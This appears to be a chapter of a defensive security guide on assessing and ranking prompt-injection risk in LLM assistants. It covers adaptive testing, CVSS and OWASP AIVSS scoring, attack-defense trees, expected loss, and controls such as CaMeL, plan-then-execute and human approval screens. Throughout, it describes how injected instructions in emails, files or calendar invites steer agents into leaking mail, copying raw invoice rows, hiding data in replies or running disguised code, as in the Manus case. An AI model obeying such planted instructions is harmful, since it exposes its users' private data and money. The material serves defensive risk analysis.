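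Suppose the fixed test produces no successes in 300 reasonably varied trials, while adaptive testers steal the price list in 2 of 20 tasks. The assessor might record a success rate of up to 1% for a mass-mailed attack that nobody has adapted to this product. For a persistent attacker who can practice, the observed rate is 10%, but with only 20 tasks the 95% interval is about 1% to 32%. More adaptive testing would narrow that interval and probably be a better use of money than another thousand fixed trials.

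The assessment should list the chance that someone attempts the attack separately from the chance that it succeeds, with its own reasons. If the team thinks there is a 20% to 50% chance that a persistent attacker tries this path in a year, the chance of a theft is between 0.2% (20% × 1%) and 16% (50% × 32%). That range is uncomfortably wide, mainly because the test was small. The small test accounts for a factor of 32 between the two ends, while uncertainty about the attacker's motives accounts for a factor of 2.5.

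The range is no longer valid once any recorded condition changes. The team can start the next test by replaying the saved messages that succeeded, but it should then let the testers adapt their attacks again, because a fix that stops those messages may not stop new versions of them.

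## Scoring and ranking attack paths

The estimate for mail theft through the office assistant, 0.2% to 16% a year, took hundreds of test emails and several assumptions. A team with 40 attack paths can rarely test them all this thoroughly, so most teams score each path and work on the highest-scoring ones first. This only helps if more dangerous paths get higher scores, and some methods don't guarantee that.

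### CVSS exploitability and impact

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The severity scores for EchoLeak and mcp-remote came from it. Its base score combines exploitability (how easy the attack is) with impact (how much damage it does). In version 3.1, exploitability is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Metric | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
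| Attack complexity (AC) | Does the attack depend on special conditions? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Must a legitimate user do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

These privilege weights apply when the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, which CVSS calls unchanged scope. An attack gets the highest possible exploitability score, 3.89, if it is simple, works over a network, and needs no account and no help from a user.

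Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each counts as 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

Suppose an outsider's email makes the office assistant leak private messages. The attack works over a network, needs no account and has low complexity. User interaction is harder to rate, because the employee doesn't have to open the email but does have to ask the assistant something. The path scores 6.5 (Medium) if the assessor counts this as user interaction and 7.5 (High) if not, so two careful assessors could put it in different bands. The scores that Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak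 were even further apart.

### An attack-defense tree for a healthcare assistant

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attack path has several steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, extend it to whole paths in a study of a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and uses outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. They consider three goals an attacker might have:

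- intervening in medical procedures, for example through false clinical advice
- leaking health records
- disrupting access to records.

Each goal has its own attack-defense tree, with the goal at the top, the ways to reach it as branches, and the individual steps as leaves. Defenses are attached to the steps they make harder. A typical path starts with the footholds an attacker needs (preconditions) and continues with the attack itself (the execution step). Three kinds of connector join the steps.

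| Connector | Meaning | Combined exploitability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Any one step is enough | The highest score among the steps | Steal a clinician's login, or intercept a web session |
| AND | The attacker needs every step, in any order | The lowest score | The model must have learned from patient records, and the attacker must have access to it |
| Ordered AND | The attacker needs every step, in sequence | The lowest score | Gain control of what reaches the model, then inject instructions |

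OR uses the highest score because an attacker with a choice will take the easiest option. Both kinds of AND use the lowest score because the attacker has to complete every step, including the hardest.

To score a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a publicly recorded vulnerability (a CVE) that resembles the step and reuse its four exploitability ratings. If several fit, they use the easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw and record their reasons.

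Impact is added only at the top of the attack tree, which represents the attacker's final goal. An attacker who takes over a clinician's session might go on to give false advice or to leak records, so the takeover has no single impact. Adding impact at every step would also count the same harm several times. Leaving impact out of the lower steps is useful with any scoring method, because the team can then reuse its analysis of a shared step for several goals.

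### The prompt-injection path

In the tree for the first goal, an attacker needs one of five footholds before injecting instructions.

| Foothold | AV | AC | PR | UI | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over a user's account | Network | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Takes over a user's computer | Network | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Is a malicious authorized user | Network | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
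| Steals an API key | Network | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Intercepts a web session | Network | High | None | None | 2.22 |

The OR rule gives the footholds a combined score of 3.89. The execution step is either direct or indirect injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi take its attack complexity from the majority of the footholds, on the theory that a fragile foothold also makes the next step harder. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step does too:

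E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The ordered-AND rule takes the lower of 3.89 and 3.89. For the impact, they rate the loss of integrity as high and the other two losses as none:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 (High)

### Comparing sets of controls

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a control as a change to one or more ratings. For example, with strong multi-factor authentication, an attacker needs high rather than low privileges to take over an account, which lowers that foothold's score from 2.84 to 1.23. They also rate each control's cost from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organization-wide program). The table shows their results for the prompt-injection path.

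| Scenario | Footholds | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one foothold (the user's computer) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all footholds and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

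Hardening one foothold has a limited effect because the attacker can use another. Hardening only the execution step, by sanitizing input and separating instructions from data, reduces the score more and may cost less. The best choice differs between paths. When attackers instead manipulate the program that coordinates the assistant's tasks, hardening execution alone gives a score of 1.62, the same as hardening all the footholds.

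According to the table, human approval of high-impact clinical actions is expensive and adds nothing once the footholds are hard to reach. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage of the method because it keeps a team from paying twice for the same risk reduction, though they still see approval as a useful failsafe. But the result follows from taking the lowest score among a path's steps. If each of two independent steps stops 90% of attacks, only 1% get past both, whereas this method would give 10%. A second barrier lowers the path's score only if it is stronger than the first.

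The structure of the tree is a more serious problem. It requires one of the five footholds even for indirect injection, but an outsider who can write to a medical knowledge base doesn't need anyone's account, computer or session. In the office assistant, the equivalent attack starts with an ordinary email. If indirect injection had its own branch with an equally easy starting point, hardening all five footholds would leave the overall score at 3.89, while hardening execution would still lower it to 2.22. This would reverse the ranking of the two strategies, and human approval would lower the score after all.

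A team should check the attack tree against its list of attack paths before calculating anything. Multi-factor authentication is worth having, but it doesn't block an attack path that starts with an email from a supplier.

### Why so many paths score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches across the three goals and give 13 of them a 7.5. Those 13 include prompt injection, tampering with the model, leaks of training data and endless loops between agents.

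They offer two explanations. They chose systems that attackers can reach over a network, usually with little difficulty and no account, and they gave each goal one high impact and no others. They argue that the base score matters less than how much exploitability changes when a team adds controls, and that the tree shows where the team should focus its effort. They also warn against treating two paths with the same score as operationally equivalent.

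Their reply is right about the tree. Two paths can score 7.5 while one depends on weak user devices and the other on a task coordinator that accepts unsigned instructions, and an engineer can see that difference in the tree without any numbers. The reply is less convincing about the changes in score, because those come from the same coarse ratings. An attack over a network can have one of only ten exploitability scores. Any control that raises attack complexity from low to high reduces the exploitability score by 43%, whether it stops a tenth of attacks or nearly all of them.

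The rules for combining scores also push results toward the maximum. OR takes the highest score in a group, and the maximum is 3.89, so a single easy foothold gives the whole group the top score. A team that lists footholds more thoroughly is more likely to find one. Choosing the most exploitable matching CVE for each leaf also pushes scores toward the maximum.

The impact scores don't separate the paths either. False clinical advice, leaked records and lost access to records all get 3.60, although false advice could kill a patient and lost access might delay an appointment. CVSS describes damage to information and systems, so a hospital needs another measure for harm to patients. Similarly, for the office assistant, leaking one unimportant email and leaking the whole mailbox might both count as a high loss of confidentiality.

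The scores omit some important conditions. A model can leak patient records from its training data only if it has memorized them. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat memorization as an assumption of the scenario, so the branch gets 7.5 whether memorization is common or rare. They also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 has no natural way to represent attacks that run up costs or trap agents in loops, and suggest redoing the analysis with CVSS 4.0, which has more detailed metrics.

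### How an extra entry point can lower the score

Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for setting the execution step's complexity has a flaw that can reverse a ranking. They set it to high when equal numbers of footholds have low and high complexity. If a system has one easy foothold and the attacker discovers a second, harder one, the execution step's complexity is therefore set to high, even though the attacker can still use the easy foothold.

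| | Easy foothold only | Easy and hard footholds |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold scores | 3.89 | 3.89 and 2.22 |
| Combined foothold score (the highest) | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Majority complexity | Low | Tie, so high |
| Execution score | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Path score (the lower of the two stages) | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Base score | 7.5 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |

The attacker has gained an option and can still use the easy foothold, but the score has dropped by one band. The tie rule leans toward a lower estimate of risk, although the paper calls it "conservative", which in security normally means leaning toward a higher one.

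The flaw also appears in the paper's simplified examples. One example has one low-complexity foothold and one high-complexity foothold, but the paper calls the result a "tie-free" majority for high. In another, a control hardens one of two easy footholds, and the execution score falls from 2.84 to 1.62 even though the other foothold is still just as easy. A team that relied on this result might leave that foothold open.

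A better rule scores each foothold together with the execution step that follows it, then takes the highest result:

E(path) = maximum over all footholds of min(E(foothold), E(execution after that foothold))

With this rule, the two-foothold example stays at 3.89, and adding an option never lowers the score. All five path scores in the control table also stay the same, so the flaw did not affect that comparison. The flaw could easily affect another team's tree, particularly if the team lists a few obscure footholds for completeness.

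In any scoring method, giving the attacker another option or removing a control should never lower the risk score. A team can check this in a few minutes with invented examples.

### CVSS scores and measured success rates

Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability scores to estimate likelihood. They base the scores on similar published vulnerabilities and their own judgment about each control, not on attacks on the assistant. Their scoring lowers exploitability by 27% for human approval, whether the clinician reads every request or approves them all without looking. The scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 3.89 doesn't mean that 39% of attacks succeed, and a fall to 1.62 doesn't mean that a control stops 58% of them.

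Measured attack success rates can differ by a factor of ten between models, but an attack path could get the same CVSS ratings with either model. Replacing a weak model with a more resistant one might therefore not change the score. If a team has tested a path, its results are better evidence of how often an attempt would succeed than a rating borrowed from another product.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, criticize CVSS more broadly. They scored 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and model theft, using CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). They found that scores varied little between attacks and concluded that many of the rating factors, especially those with a few fixed values,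 are poorly suited to attacks on language models.

The researchers averaged ratings from three language models and checked the models' reasoning. Averaging tends to pull ratings toward the middle, which could explain some of the lack of variation. The researchers also tested this approach on nine older vulnerabilities with published ratings. The models' CVSS ratings matched exactly for seven, but their SSVC ratings matched for only one. The CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, since they could have seen the published ratings during training.

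Attacks may receive similar scores because they are similarly severe, so low variation doesn't prove that a scoring system is wrong. Attacks scored without a specific deployment in mind are also unlikely to receive very different scores, because the same injection can be harmless in a chat window and serious in a mailbox. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue similarly that scoring whole paths lets CVSS distinguish between risks. But most of their own paths received the same score, which supports Mansour Bahar and Wazan's criticism more than it answers it.

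### OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what an agent can do. OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP requires the starting score to be CVSS 4.0, so the healthcare study's 7.5 can't be used because it is a CVSS 3.1 score.

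The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changing identities
- interaction with other agents
- self-modification

The formula is

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or no mitigation to 0.67 for strong mitigation.

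In OWASP's prompt-injection example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does little damage. The ten factors add up to 6.5, someone has demonstrated the attack, and there is no mitigation:

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

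OWASP advises teams to respond to a large uplift like this by restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding oversight, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is good advice, and CVSS alone wouldn't lead a team to it.

The score is sensitive to the self-modification rating. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under OWASP's own definitions, however, an agent gets a full point if it can change its tools or control flow, or run code it has written, and half a point if it can change only its own prompts or configuration. With half a point, the score would be 6.7 (Medium).

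The formula also gives every factor the same weight. The assistant in the example has no access to outside tools, which would normally greatly limit the damage. If it had full access to tools but was completely transparent, the sum would still be 6.5. An agent that can move money could therefore receive the same uplift as one whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

AIVSS scores cluster at the high end even more than the scores in the healthcare study. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. Strong mitigation multiplies any score by 0.67, so even a 10.0 becomes 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP calls this multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report their experience.

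OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ratings as though the distances between them were meaningful. A team is better off using the ten factors as a checklist and keeping the score, if it needs one, as a rough label.

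### Microsoft's severity classification

In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced an update to its "bug bar" that classifies vulnerabilities in AI systems by severity. The update introduced three new top-level categories and gave outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers a common basis for discussing how serious a reported flaw was. An earlier guide to sorting AI security bugs, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), now refers readers to this classification for severity levels.

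One of the new categories Microsoft uses is inference manipulation, which covers flaws that let an attacker change the model's response to individual requests without changing the model. The classification is a guideline based on the type of flaw, and Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Categories like these suit a supplier that has to handle many reports consistently. They are less useful to a customer, because Microsoft doesn't know what a particular company's mailboxes contain or which plugins its employees have added. If a supplier rates a flaw as moderate, a customer should still check which attack paths the flaw completes in its own deployment.

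Microsoft's separate classification for Windows has a rule that would also be useful for LLM applications. If an attacker can combine a flaw with intended behavior to carry out a more serious kind of attack, the flaw gets the more serious rating. Under this rule, an injection that appears only to change the office assistant's answer would get the rating for data theft if the assistant can also send mail, even though the mail function has no flaw.

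### Expected loss

Expected loss uses units that mean the same thing for every path:

expected annual loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

Suppose a theft of mail would cost the office assistant's company $250,000. With a 0.2% to 16% chance of one theft a year, the expected annual loss is $500 to $40,000. Suppose the assistant also gives a wrong delivery date 20 to 40 times a year, at an average cost of $300. The expected annual loss from these errors is $6,000 to $12,000. CVSS doesn't score the wrong dates because they involve no vulnerability and no attacker, but their expected loss might be higher than the theft's.

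The two ranges overlap, so the company can't tell which problem is larger. Ranking them by the midpoint of each range would produce a definite order but hide the uncertainty. A larger adaptive test might show which is larger.

A team can add expected losses across paths, even when the paths share a step, as long as it doesn't count the same loss twice. It can't add CVSS scores this way, because two paths that each score 5.0 aren't equivalent to one that scores 10.

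Attack paths with the same expected loss can have very different worst cases. A 20% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $20 million both have an expected loss of $20,000, but a small company might survive only the smaller loss. The assessment should record a plausible worst case alongside the expected loss.

The main objection to expected loss is that teams often have to guess the inputs, and a dollar figure can make a guess look like a measurement. This is a good reason to give ranges and record the source of each number, but not to prefer CVSS, because an assessor who rates complexity as "low" is also judging likelihood, only less visibly.

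### When ordered categories are enough

Categories such as Low, Medium and High are enough when the decision depends only on order. If one path is both more likely and more harmful than another, any sensible method will rank it first. If a team can fix both paths immediately, it doesn't need to rank them. Categories also work well for deciding which reports an engineer should read today. SSVC is designed for such decisions and uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for agents to accompany AIVSS.

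Rankings based on categories of likelihood and harm are less reliable when one of two paths is more likely and the other more harmful, or when the categories are wide. For example, a company might rate any annual chance below 10% as Low and anything higher as High, and any loss between $10,000 and $1 million as Medium.

| Path | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
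| A | 9% | $900,000 | Low likelihood, Medium impact | $81,000 |
| B | 11% | $12,000 | High likelihood, Medium impact | $1,320 |

The categories rank B above A, although A's expected loss is about 60 times larger. Narrower categories would help, but they could still rank a pair near a boundary in the wrong order.

A team needs to estimate the expected loss from an attack path in money when it has to compare that loss with the price of a control, set aside funds, or choose between one large risk and many small ones. It also needs numerical estimates of harm when applications differ in scale. The same flaw could have the same CVSS score in an assistant with 400 users and one with 4 million, even though the expected number of victims differs by a factor of 10,000.

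Counts are a better measure of some harms than money. A hospital could estimate how many patients a year might receive a wrong dose, how many records might leak, and how many hours clinicians might be without access. It would still have to decide how much each matters, but the people responsible for patients could make that decision openly. The healthcare study gives all three goals the same score, 3.60, which hides that decision.

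## Choosing controls and deciding what risk to accept

A team with a ranked list of attack paths knows which to address first but still has to decide how. Two controls can lower a path's score equally but deserve very different degrees of trust, so it helps to start by examining what each control does to the path.

### What a control does to an attack path

The table groups controls against mail theft through the office assistant by kind, starting with the kind a team should normally consider first.

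| What the control does | Example | Effect on the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a link | Never load outside email into a context that can send messages | The chance of harm by this path falls to zero | Employees lose a useful feature, and a forgotten link restores the path |
| Reduces the authority at the end | Send only to addresses that the employee typed | A manipulated model can do less | The attacker can still change what the message says |
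| Makes an attempt less likely to work | Add a classifier that detects injections, or switch to a more resistant model | The model follows fewer malicious instructions | Attackers can rephrase and try again |
| Limits the damage afterwards | Set an hourly limit, keep logs, prepare to cancel credentials | Each successful attack costs less | A single message may be enough |

The first two kinds of control take priority because they work even when the model does what the attacker wants. The order isn't strict, because an email assistant that can't read email is pointless, and a team can often switch on a classifier the same day. A control also has to cover every route to the harm, as the five footholds in the healthcare study showed.

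### Why rules outside the model support stronger claims

If the function that sends mail rejects every address outside the company, the team can claim that the model cannot use it to email outsiders, whatever an attacker writes. An engineer can check this by reading the function's code. For an instruction in the system prompt or a classifier that scans incoming mail, the team can only claim a rate, such as "2 of 300 test attacks worked", and new wording or a new model could change that rate.

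Test results can hide this difference. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, both with no added defense and inside their strictest design. They point out that the result with no added defense may mean only that the attacks were too weak. The result inside the strictest design has an explanation that also applies to untested attacks.

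A defense can also stop every attack by keeping the application from doing most of its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports tests on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. One defense, a filter that disables tools the task doesn't seem to need, stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% with no defense.

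Rules outside the model can fail too. In the same study, a check on email recipients never fired, so it caused no false alarms and gave no protection. A team should therefore test every rule with a request that the rule must reject.

### What classifiers and instructions still contribute

Probabilistic defenses are often worth having because they have few drawbacks. In *The Same Zero*, strengthening the prompt against injections lowered the attack success rate from 4.3% to 1.9% without reducing the number of completed tasks. The attacks were ready-made, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

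*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) notes that when an application uses a detection system, an attacker must deceive both the detector and the model. The detector adds little protection if it misses the same messages that fool the model, and a message that resembles ordinary business correspondence may get past both.

Classifiers also record failed attacks, which gives the team some evidence of how often people try to attack the application. They shouldn't be the only protection against a loss the company couldn't bear.

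### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six patterns for agents with narrower tasks. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
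| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Use the request to cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get one document misclassified |
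| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, while another reads that text without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

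Plan-then-execute suits a request such as "send today's schedule to my boss, John Doe":

1. Before it reads the calendar, the model plans two calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John.
2. The application reads the calendar, which contains an outsider's invitation with instructions to forward private mail.
3. The model may try to obey, but the software refuses any call outside the plan.
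4. The model writes the body of the email, and the software sends it to John.

The attacker can still change what John reads. The pattern also protects much less if the planned tools are powerful. If an agent has planned only to find and move files, an attacker could still get it to find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department:

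1. The software gives each file to a separate copy of a model that has no tools.
2. Each copy may answer only yes or no, and the software rejects anything else.
3. The software collects the files marked yes.
4. Another model writes and sends the email. It shouldn't read the files' text, because instructions in them could then reach a model with tools.

An attacker who sends a malicious file can now do little more than get it marked as an invoice. A fake invoice would achieve the same, so someone still has to check invoices before paying them.

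### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a code-then-execute design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts fit together. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send the delivery date in a supplier's latest email to Maria in the warehouse:

1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to Maria.
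2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model never sees the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter labels the date with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from the date inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the function, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

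Instructions in the email can't add a second message, because the program sends only one. The labels protect against attacks that don't change the program. For example, if the employee had asked the assistant to write to "the contact named in the email", the attacker could have supplied their own address. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would block that call.

### What CaMeL costs

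*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document that contained a payment request, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the benchmark counted a verbatim quotation from hotel reviews as a successful injection.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and found that, on the median task, it used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters. Agents that operate a whole computer can cost even more. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and up to $18.37 with redundant checks added.

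Unfinished work is probably the bigger drawback. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, and Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. The last row shows Randori, their own agent.

| Test | Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
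| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 (75%) |

The SecureClaw system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Both reruns come from researchers with a competing design, who may have configured CaMeL less well than its inventors would. The banking test also ran only 16 tasks, three times each, so its completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more. Still, both reruns suggest that strict policies prevent a lot of legitimate work.

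### CaMeL's successors

Randori recovers some of that work through endorsement. When the planning model writes its program, it can declare that certain untrusted values are acceptable for a particular use. It does this before the agent reads any outside data, so an attacker can't influence the declaration. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

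Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter assigns labels. If a secret value causes the program to skip a line, the variable on that line keeps its public label, and a later message can reveal the secret. Such errors matter because a guarantee depends on the software that enforces it. Garby and colleagues have machine-checked proofs for the interpreter that Randori runs on, but the proofs assume that a developer has labeled the data sources correctly.

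CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs. For example, a security team might forbid its agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step. CaMeLoT rejects the program beforehand and shows the model where the violation is, so the model can fix it. The check may also reject some safe programs.

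Peters-Gill and colleagues found a problem with CaMeL in multi-agent systems. One agent can correctly handle an outsider's text as data, then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model reads the attacker's text. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

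On average across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. In a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. This loss may therefore shrink as models improve. But these tests ran without any policies enabled, and policies caused most of the loss in the banking tests.

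### False content in a permitted action

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The payment was part of the plan, so the design allowed it. Garby and colleagues point to similar failures in other systems and see them as a limit of any defense based on where data comes from.

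The office assistant would have the same problem if a supplier's email gave a false bank account number. CaMeL could correctly extract and display the number without violating any policy, and the employee could still pay a thief. A better control is to compare the account number with the one the company already has on file, or to call the supplier on a known phone number.

Drafted replies carry a related risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide private data in an ordinary reply using invisible characters. Software can remove these characters, but it can't catch every wording that reveals private data.

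### What human approval can catch

Human approval, one of the safeguards in Meta's Rule of Two, helps only if the approver can recognize an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected instructions cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and the recipient and file name look fine.

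They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
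| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped considerably. The evidence that organizing it helped further is weaker, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

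Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Employees might do worse, since they would see long runs of harmless requests and stop expecting an attack. But they would know their own work better than volunteers know an invented case.

The software behind the best screen traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test with one agent, where the software could block actions itself, it cut the rate of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Software should block the violations it can recognize and leave people to judge the cases it can't.

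### How often to ask

User approval becomes less reliable when agents request it often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

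A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. It also recommends that the approval prompt show whether the action is reversible.

Suppose the 400 employees who use the office assistant each had to approve five messages a day. At 33 seconds each, the 2,000 approvals would take about 18 hours of staff time daily, and few people would keep reading carefully. If the assistant required approval only for messages to new outside addresses, and these were one message in 20, approvals would take less than an hour of staff time a day.

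*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that help run scientific computations. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but needs approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, where it could change its own permissions.

The screen for the few requests that remain should show the real recipient, the complete message and attachments, and where their contents came from. The software must then send exactly what the employee approved. Asking a second model to approve actions would save time, but it is another probabilistic defense. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the user's request.

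### Why a late warning is not prevention

The AI agent Manus had a safeguard that recognized malicious instructions in email and notified the owner. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs sent Manus a message containing harmless test code disguised in an unusual way. While decoding the message, the agent ran the code on the server where it was working. Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. The researchers reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

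In this case, the safeguard only limited the damage, though anyone who tested it with obvious attacks may have thought it would block them. An owner who reads its warning can disconnect the agent and replace its credentials, but can't undo what the code has already done. A reviewer should therefore check whether the application waits for a safeguard's verdict before acting, and what it does if no verdict arrives.

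Delaying an action can sometimes let an alert arrive in time to prevent harm. If the office assistant held outgoing mail for ten minutes, an alert during that time could still stop a message. The delay would not prevent a leak through a remote image.

### Accepting, reducing, transferring or avoiding a risk

The company can avoid the risk of stolen mail by removing the assistant's ability to send messages. It can transfer some of the cost to an insurer, though insurance won't recover the messages or repair relations with the customers who wrote them. Otherwise, it can reduce the risk and accept what is left.

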